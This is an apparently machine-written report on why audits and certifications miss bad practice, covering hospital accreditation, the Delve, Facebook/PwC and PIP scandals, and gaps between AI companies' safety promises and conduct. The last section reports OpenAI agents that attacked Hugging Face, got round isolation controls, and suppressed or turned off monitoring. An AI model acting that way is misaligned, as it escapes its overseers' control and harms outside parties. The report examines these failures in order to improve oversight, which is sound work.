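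Accreditors may also find a problem but grade it as minor. They must refuse accreditation to a new applicant with a serious deficiency, but can accept a lesser one if the facility has an acceptable plan to fix it. CMS reports that accreditors sometimes described a more serious problem in their notes than their grade indicated, which suggests that they refused too few applicants. This is a failure of reporting, the second of DeAngelo's two steps. CMS staff noticed it only because they read the notes as well as the grades, and they can raise the grade. A regulator could check AI audits the same way, since rereading an examiner's working papers takes much less work than repeating the examination.

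Accreditors have commercial reasons to be lenient. The facilities they inspect can switch to a competitor, and NCHR, an American health research group, objected in a comment to CMS that accreditors have long sold consulting as well as accreditation. An accreditor that finds serious faults at a hospital it has advised is also criticising its own advice. The validation surveys don't compare accreditors that sell consulting with those that don't, so they can't show how much this conflict of interest matters.

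For years, CMS made matters worse by scoring accreditors on whether they notified facilities on time, put the required information in their letters and kept a database up to date. Average scores ranged from 85% to 99% between 2017 and 2019, so CMS retired most of these measures, as it does when everyone scores well. It acknowledged that the measures were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors judged compliance. During the same period, accreditors missed serious deficiencies at most of the hospitals that had them.

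### Behaviour during inspection week

An inspection may also mislead because the inspector never sees an ordinary week. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) tested this by comparing Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 American hospitals during a Joint Commission visit with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The visits were unannounced, and the two groups of patients had similar illnesses and backgrounds. Because both groups came from the same hospitals, differences in quality between hospitals couldn't explain any difference in outcomes between the two groups.

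Among patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for small patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The margin of error ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the effect could be close to zero. It was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. When Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real dates produced a bigger drop than 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

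The improvement was outside the areas that inspectors concentrate on. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that rates of hospital-acquired infection and most other safety indicators didn't change. Barnett and colleagues suggest that doctors and nurses were generally more careful because someone was watching, though they couldn't establish which decisions changed. Barnett compares this to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

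Patients treated during the inspection week benefited, but the inspector saw a slightly safer hospital than the one patients normally use, which is a problem for anyone relying on the inspection. The study may understate the difference. Inspections came every 18 to 36 months, so a hospital that had gone two years without one knew that a visit was likely, and its staff may also have been more careful in the weeks before it.

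*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* shows a larger swing at a single hospital that researchers followed for several years. Its performance rose steeply before the accreditation survey, dropped immediately afterwards, and then levelled off. Seven measures fell significantly after the survey and two rose. Some of the improvement lasted through the next three years. One hospital isn't enough to establish how common this pattern is, but it is what one would expect when staff know that the surveyors won't return for a long time.

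Surprise visits are the usual remedy, but the evidence for them is disappointing. The Joint Commission adopted them in 2006, and GAO had expected them to help because inspectors would see hospitals that hadn't prepared. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports a Danish trial in which unannounced surveys detected no more quality problems than announced ones. In the United States, accreditors' combined miss rate for infection control, patients' rights and governance was about the same in 2019 as before the change. Surprise visits prevent hospitals from tidying up in advance, but inspectors can still miss problems they don't know to look for or leave out ones they are reluctant to record.

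AI auditors have an advantage over hospital inspectors, who can't watch last month's ward rounds, because a company's software can record every test run and approval with a date. An auditor could compare the weeks around the audit with the rest of the year. If approvals normally took ten minutes but took two days while the auditor was in the building, that would suggest the company had changed its behaviour for the audit, which interviews probably wouldn't reveal. The comparison works only if the company can't edit the logs.

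### Better outcomes and poor detection

Accreditation may still benefit patients, even though accreditors miss so much. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five found no effect, and no study concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. Some of the favourable studies found lower death rates at hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards than at hospitals that didn't. This comparison has the same weakness as Aravind and Christmann's comparison of plants, since a hospital with good managers and enough nurses will probably comply better and lose fewer patients anyway. The comparative studies of death rates also covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

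These results are consistent with the validation surveys. A hospital can improve by working through a list of requirements before the accreditor arrives, and the accreditor can then overlook most of what is still wrong. Preparation may also explain the OHSAS 18001 results, since the Danish accident rates were already lower two years before certification. An AI company might likewise become safer by preparing for an audit, but that improvement would not show that the auditor would have caught a serious lapse.

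### From rechecking hospitals to watching inspectors

The validation surveys stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and CMS carried out none in fiscal 2021. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* explains that CMS has since replaced them with observations. It hires two national contractors, which send one observer for each inspector on the accreditor's team to watch the inspection. The observers don't inspect the hospital separately. CMS expects to do fewer observations than it did surveys.

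The new method has several advantages. Observers see the hospital on the same day as the accreditor, so there is no dispute about what changed in 60 days. Hospitals avoid a second inspection. Observers can also see why an inspector missed something, for example because nobody went up to the roof or asked to see the drug cupboard, whereas the old surveys could show only that the accreditor's report lacked a finding.

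The accreditor's staff now know when someone is checking them. In Gujarat, the backcheckers came unannounced after the auditors had left, so auditors had to measure properly at every plant in case it was in the sample. An accreditor's inspectors need to be thorough only when an observer is with them. If they respond as hospital staff do during inspection week, CMS will measure how well they can inspect when watched and will no longer know how well they usually inspect.

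## Cases in which a clean attestation hid bad practice

CMS's validation surveys showed how often hospital accreditors missed serious problems, but usually not how they missed them. Scandals reveal more about this because leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries expose documents that auditors and their clients normally keep private. Three cases are especially well documented: SOC 2 reports arranged by the startup Delve, privacy assessments of Facebook, and the certification of PIP breast implants. The facts about Delve are still in dispute.

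### Delve and its clients' SOC 2 reports

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's software helps companies assemble the policies, forms and screenshots they need for a SOC 2 report. An audit firm then signs the report, vouching for the company's security controls.

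In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet linking to their draft reports had been open to the public. It also claimed that Delve, not the auditors, was producing the reports. Someone at one of those clients compared notes with people at others and published the results under a pseudonym in March 2026. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak contained the same sentence about scanning devices.

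The auditors' conclusions are more troubling than the shared descriptions. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports had identical tests and results. In each, the auditor wrote that some controls could not be tested because the client had suffered no security incident, made no significant change to key staff and lost no customers. If each client had a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about two in a million. The sentence on security incidents was also missing the same word in every report. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram.

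The clients' own records may have been false too. DeepDelver alleges that Delve offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it marked employees' security training and background checks as complete when neither had been done. DeepDelver's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave the company's customers false answers about its security. DeepDelver therefore saw the process up close, but also had a reason to blame Delve.

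Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company issues no audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports. It attributes the shared wording to standard sets of controls, and describes the pre-filled minutes as templates for clients to edit. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik accuses an attacker of buying the service under false pretences, stealing company data and mixing it with fabricated claims. Kaushik also apologises to customers and concedes that Delve "fell short" of its own standard. Delve has since removed some audit firms from its network, offered free re-audits and halted any automation that touches audit work.

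Standard controls are a reasonable explanation for similar descriptions, but a poor one for identical conclusions, which an auditor is supposed to reach separately for each client. Delve's better defence is that the leaked files were drafts, which auditors could still correct. DeepDelver compared some of them with the final reports on clients' websites and found that the only difference in the text was the auditor's signature. This still doesn't prove that the auditors skipped the tests, since they could have done them and then signed the drafts unchanged. The auditors' working papers should show whether they did the tests. Whether someone stole the spreadsheet doesn't affect its accuracy.

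The startup accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow have announced moves to rival platforms. These are commercial decisions, not findings of fraud. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

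A customer who receives one SOC 2 report can't see that hundreds of other companies have the same one, and confidentiality agreements make it hard for customers to compare. The accountants who carry out peer reviews can compare reports if they open more than one file. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that in May 2026 the AICPA told them a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of higher risk may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. The guidance does not name Delve, but this check would have taken an afternoon to expose the pattern that DeepDelver describes.

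Some customers came close to finding the problem without any comparison. DeepDelver's company found that many large buyers accepted its report without reading it, but stricter ones asked for the risk assessment and the results of the penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in. The company had never had a penetration test, and it lost several deals because it couldn't answer such questions honestly.

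### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The resulting order, in effect from 2012, also barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much user data it let third parties access, or what it did to verify their privacy protections. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. For the two years to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance that users' information was protected, according to The Express Tribune's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period*.

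Meanwhile, Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with the firm or its partners. The data came from a researcher's personality quiz, which collected information about the people who took it and their friends. The privacy group EPIC dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016, so it overlapped with two of PwC's assessments.

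Facebook designed the programme that PwC tested so, as with SOC 2, the company largely decided what the examiner would test. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that the programme consisted of nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, and that it had given PwC the documentation for them. If none of the controls required Facebook to find out what app developers did with the data they took, PwC could have found all 61 in good order while the data went to Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders can't easily check whether there was such a control, because the FTC released the 2017 assessment with heavy redactions. EPIC (2018) had to file a freedom of information request to get its copy.

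The FTC's letters show that it had little direct contact with the assessor. In June 2015 it wrote to Facebook asking for PwC to verify in detail how the assessment had covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and understood that Facebook would forward it. PwC explained that the assessment excluded businesses still operating independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. It did offer to speak to FTC staff directly. But when the FTC asked a similar question two years later, PwC again replied through Facebook, saying that the company's description of its process was consistent with the report. The FTC had ordered the assessment, but it learned of these limits through the company being assessed, and only after the report was finished. Its questions in these letters concerned acquisitions, not outside apps.

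Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015, and *The Guardian* reported on it that December, 14 months before the assessment period ended. 9to5Mac noted that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC or was obliged to. If Facebook didn't tell PwC, then PwC missed a problem that a newspaper search would have turned up. If PwC did know, it must have decided that the incident didn't change its opinion. That decision may have been defensible, because reasonable assurance allows for individual failures and Facebook had cut off most apps' access to friends' data in the spring of 2015, soon after the period began. An ordinary user who heard that PwC had found the controls effective would probably not have guessed any of this.

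The transfer became a scandal in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, described it to journalists. PwC's next assessment was not clean. The firm wrote in 2019 that it could not complete the work but would have found the privacy controls not effective enough if it had, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The FTC was investigating Facebook at the time. Facebook's controls might have become worse since 2017, but it is at least as likely that PwC looked harder, or judged more strictly, once it knew that others were checking, which also made auditors in Gujarat more accurate.

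Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations, which went beyond Cambridge Analytica. The new order also requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company is complying. These certificates are self-reports, but they put him personally at risk if they are false. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that a later independent assessment was critical. Paid assessors can evidently criticize a company, at least when a regulator is watching it closely.

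PwC would have had a better chance of finding the problem if it had started with the data that left Facebook. It could have listed the apps that took the most user information and asked some of their developers what they had done with it. A dishonest developer might have lied, but a small quiz that had collected data on millions of people who never used it should have looked suspicious anyway. This kind of work costs more than testing a client's list of controls. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, complained to the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do privacy oversight "on the cheap".

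### PIP breast implants

PIP, a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants in many countries. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, the kind of outside assessor that the EU's AI Act also uses for some high-risk systems. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which examined the implants' design and audited the company's quality system. TÜV did not certify that any particular implant contained the approved gel, though a patient could easily have thought it did.

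PIP had in fact filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and relied on the quality records PIP showed them. They never examined its business records or had any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told his staff to hide the truth from the auditors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013. By contrast, nobody has shown that Facebook falsified what it gave PwC.

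The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. The surgeons had seen the product fail and had no reason to protect PIP, but their reports came too late for the women who already had the implants.

PIP's purchasing records could have exposed the fraud years earlier. If a manufacturer has sold 40,000 implants but bought only enough approved gel for 10,000, something is wrong, even if its quality manual is in order. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the switch to unapproved gel. A manufacturer can't safely alter its invoices, because the supplier has its own copies. A cloud provider's bills could serve the same purpose at an AI company.

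In Schmitt's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But the evidence that should have prompted a closer look was in records that TÜV had no general duty to examine. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts have disagreed about TÜV's liability, and the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that it had been negligent.

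The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. Surprise visits to Danish and American hospitals did little to help inspectors find more problems, but those hospitals were mostly not hiding anything. PIP had to clear away evidence before each visit, so auditors who turned up unexpectedly would have had a much better chance of seeing the wrong silicone. Five years is still a long time between unannounced visits to a company that commits fraud every day.

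### Tips, leaks and outside audits

None of the three problems came out through the next scheduled audit. The Delve allegations began with a leak, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica exposed the transfer of Facebook data, and surgeons' reports led inspectors to PIP. Occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to steal from or deceive their employers, shows a similar pattern. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about such cases. In successive editions of its *Report to the Nations*, tips have exposed far more of these frauds than any other method, and employees have been the largest source of tips. External audits have exposed only a small percentage.

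External auditors can catch a much larger share of the frauds they have a chance to find than their share of detected cases suggests. Suppose tips expose 60 of 100 frauds before the yearly audit, and the auditor then finds 20 of the remaining 40. The auditor has found half of the frauds still hidden at the time of the audit, but only a quarter of the 80 detected overall. The ACFE's cases are also not a random sample, and they exclude frauds that nobody ever discovers.

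Tips about bad safety practice are probably less likely than tips about occupational fraud. An employer usually wants to know if an accountant is stealing from it, but a company that skips a safety test to release a product early may not want to hear about it, and an employee who reports the omission risks their career. A skipped test also doesn't produce visible signs of personal gain, such as a colleague's unexplained new car. However, many people at an AI company may know whether a test took place, including the engineers who would have run it and the managers who were waiting for the result.

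Tips are more useful for starting an investigation than for settling one. A leaker may be angry, work for a competitor or have seen only part of the story, and Kaushik accuses DeepDelver of selecting evidence to do harm. DeepDelver had already partly answered this objection by posting the leaked reports, so anyone could count the repeated sentences. Wylie's account could likewise be checked against Facebook's own data and testimony. A tip without documents gives an outsider much less evidence, but it can still help an auditor decide which records to request.

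### What three scandals leave out

A single case can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, and can refute a claim that a form of attestation always works. The PIP case proves that a manufacturer can deceive an accredited certifier for years if the certifier announces its visits and doesn't check the invoices. An AI company or its auditor can decide to check invoices without knowing how common such deception is.

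But these cases can't be used to estimate how often clean reports are false. When an auditor finds a problem early and the client fixes it, there is usually no leak, lawsuit or newspaper story. If certifiers had stopped a hundred other manufacturers from using the wrong silicone, few people outside those companies would know. A false clean report that nobody exposes leaves no scandal either, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Collecting more scandals would not correct either bias, so the rates have to come from backchecks.

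The missed check also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Comparing purchases with sales seemed natural once people knew that PIP had bought the wrong silicone, but in 2005 a TÜV auditor with a few days at the factory could have thought of dozens of other checks, most of which would have found nothing. The useful distinction is between checks that depend on guessing the particular fraud and checks that would catch many different ones. Comparing five of an auditor's reports with one another, or a company's records with a supplier's, takes little time and doesn't require knowing in advance what the auditor or company has done wrong.

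## Comparing AI companies' public promises with their conduct

Outsiders can look for gaps between AI companies' promises and their practice by comparing a promise in one published document with the evidence in another. The companies publish their safety frameworks, some of their test results, and a document about each major model, usually called a system card or model card. Comparing these documents takes few resources and doesn't require permission, a leak, or a lawsuit, but the companies wrote most of the evidence and chose what to publish.

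### Turning promises into scores

A promise has to be specific before anyone can check it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to score, but a reader can find out whether a company published the results of a test for biological weapons risk for every model it released in 2026. A researcher therefore breaks each promise into questions like this one, looks for public evidence, scores each answer and decides how to score questions for which there is no evidence.

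How a researcher treats missing information can change a company's score a great deal. Suppose a company made ten promises, and public documents show that it kept five and broke one but don't cover the other four. The company scores 50% if the researcher counts those four as broken and 83% (5 of 6) if the researcher leaves them out. The true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, they split a commitment to prioritise research on societal risks into four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, take steps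 to advance privacy, and take steps to protect children? A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't or if the researchers found none. The researchers didn't use leaks, news reports or outside analyses, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, or 4 indicators, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

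Companies scored especially low on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Much of this is probably because the scoring counted silence as failure. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, promised publication, and a company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it detects them. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own.

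The scores can also be too generous. A promise to "take steps" to protect children is easy to keep, and the evidence for a score of 1 is the company's own account. OpenAI's 83% means that it published evidence on most of its commitments, but no outsider confirmed that it kept them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been met, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months. The White House commitments of 2026 are somewhat easier to score, since a company either has or hasn't hired an external auditor by 31 December.

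### Scores for what frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Omissions are less of a problem in this study, because a framework that doesn't mention an internal audit doesn't promise one.

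Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they calculated that a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without developing new practices.

The difference between the median score and what a company would earn by copying the best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider would struggle to show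 that a company had broken its promise.

Several of these scores are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by late May. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published new or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found these frameworks fuller than before, but also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. It credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, and urges Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up audits of its framework.

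A high score for a framework isn't evidence that the company follows it, and a company with a poor framework may run good tests that it never promised. A detailed framework also gives outsiders more chances to catch the company breaking it. DeepSeek and Mistral, which the institute urges to publish full frameworks, have made far fewer promises that they could break. Counting known breaches alone would therefore make some of the companies with the vaguest promises look best.

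### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade conduct as well as policy. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, research papers and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent companies a survey on matters such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models. Seven experts graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

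| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The safety framework grades mainly cover what companies have written, while the risk assessment grades cover the tests they have carried out. Five companies scored lower on risk assessment than on safety frameworks, and only Google DeepMind scored higher. The differences are small and the experts chose their own weights, so this is weak evidence that practice lags behind policy. The overall grade combines both with indicators that measure neither, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

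The institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts public criticism of the company.

In a survey, a company can describe practices it hasn't published, which a search would miss. But the answers are self-reports, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. The other four companies received a D- or an F overall, which may partly reflect missing evidence.

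The institute stopped collecting evidence about a month before OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then led the index on risk assessment because of its broad tests and work with outside testers. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying models widely inside the company. This advice addressed a relevant weakness, but the institute couldn't tell from public documents and a survey how well OpenAI was monitoring its experiments.

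### Alleged breaches in the companies' own documents

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compares AI companies' releases with their safety frameworks. Its best-known complaints concern OpenAI and SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

In February 2026, OpenAI said its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to classify risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy requires safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

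OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Its tests hadn't shown such autonomy, but it said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

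The dispute is partly about what OpenAI's rule means and partly about how autonomously the model can act. Outsiders can argue about the wording as well as OpenAI can, but they can't settle the second question without better tests. OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had clarified the rule before the release instead of in the document that accompanied it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

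The watchdog made a simpler complaint in September. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the California law, each new model should receive a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. However, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

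Anyone can verify that the tiers are missing from the system cards. But staff may have assigned tiers privately, so the cards can't show whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or did it without publishing the tiers. The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a finding on either complaint.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's own findings in disputes with other companies, so it is the accuser's account. The case against xAI is the easiest to follow because it depends on a number. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but if the published rule had no such exception, the release plainly broke it.

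The Google case depends more on inference. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the watchdog that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Google may have run good tests without publishing them.

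A company can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is still a good reason to want outsiders to check such decisions, since the records of a company that gave in to the pressure would show that it had passed the test.

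### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. The California Attorney General's Office had earlier announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

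The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its experiments. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI, by its own account, learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The court hasn't yet ruled on these claims.

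In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition, the public list covered at most about a third of them. As with employers' injury reports in Washington State, checking the listed incidents would not have revealed the missing ones. The larger number also came from OpenAI, and the state says the company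 refused to provide details of every incident it knew about.

The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex looks more important after the attack. Some experts have since questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, and Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute had concerned the same kind of safeguard. This doesn't show that safeguards were missing or that their absence caused the attack. But a watchdog using only public documents had raised questions about this part of OpenAI's safety work five months earlier.

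### Lapses that companies disclosed themselves

Some lapses become public only because a company admits them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page of updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy, including an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
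- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which help testers find out the most a model can do.
- In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish a sixfold safety buffer.

The delay is the easiest to understand and probably the least important, while weak elicitation could matter much more. One of the missing techniques was best-of-N, which takes several answers from the model and keeps the best. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including a success. A tester who tries once could easily conclude that the model lacks an ability that an attacker who keeps trying would find. Some tests also lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step.

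The buffer was meant to ensure that a model that passed the tests would stay below the danger threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up about sixfold. Anthropic had promised this margin, but it explained that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the delay, but an outsider couldn't check it for the weak tests, whose limitations Anthropic had described in an internal report. The company also extended the evaluation interval to six months to avoid rushed work, resolved the ambiguity about autonomy tasks and noted the problem with the buffer in the new policy. These rule changes may all be sensible, but they would reduce the number of future breaches even if the tests stayed the same.

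The page, last updated in May 2026, has no later list of this kind. The page also says that in February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

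OpenAI has disclosed more serious problems. It announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, after Hugging Face alerted it, and described in an August report how its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. In October, according to Boone, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this from system cards. Bonta then cited the October report in his lawsuit, which may make other companies more cautious about publishing similar findings.

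Anthropic also has an internal channel for staff who suspect it has broken its policy. It gave employees an expanded version of its noncompliance reporting and anti-retaliation policy in February 2026 and posted the update publicly in March. The new version adds ways to report a problem and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option should help when a rule is ambiguous, since an employee who isn't sure whether a late or altered test counts as a breach may not want to make a formal accusation. Outsiders can't tell from the policy whether anyone uses the channel. A yearly count of reports, with what Anthropic did about them, would be better evidence.

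### Which gaps came to light

These sources differ in the kinds of practice gap they revealed or could have revealed.

| Source | Skipped step | False record | Step that doesn't achieve what the company claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study by Wang and colleagues | Found missing proof, which may mean only that the company published nothing | Could not reveal one, because it relied on company documents | Could not reveal one, because it checked whether a company acted, not how well |
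| Framework scores by Stelling and colleagues | Could not reveal one, because they scored only promises | Could not reveal one | Found weak plans, but could not show how they worked in practice |
| AI Safety Index | Found tests that companies hadn't reported | Could reveal one only if public sources contradicted a company | Experts criticised some methods from published descriptions |
| Midas Project's complaints | Alleged missing safeguards, tiers and evaluations | Could reveal one only through contradictions, as it suspects with Deep Think | Questioned OpenAI's proxies for autonomy, but could not test them |
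| California's complaint | Alleges that OpenAI broke internal policies | Alleges misleading public statements | Alleges that isolation and monitoring failed |
| Anthropic's 2024 list | Revealed late evaluations | Unlikely to reveal one, since the company would have to expose itself | Revealed weak elicitation and an untested buffer |

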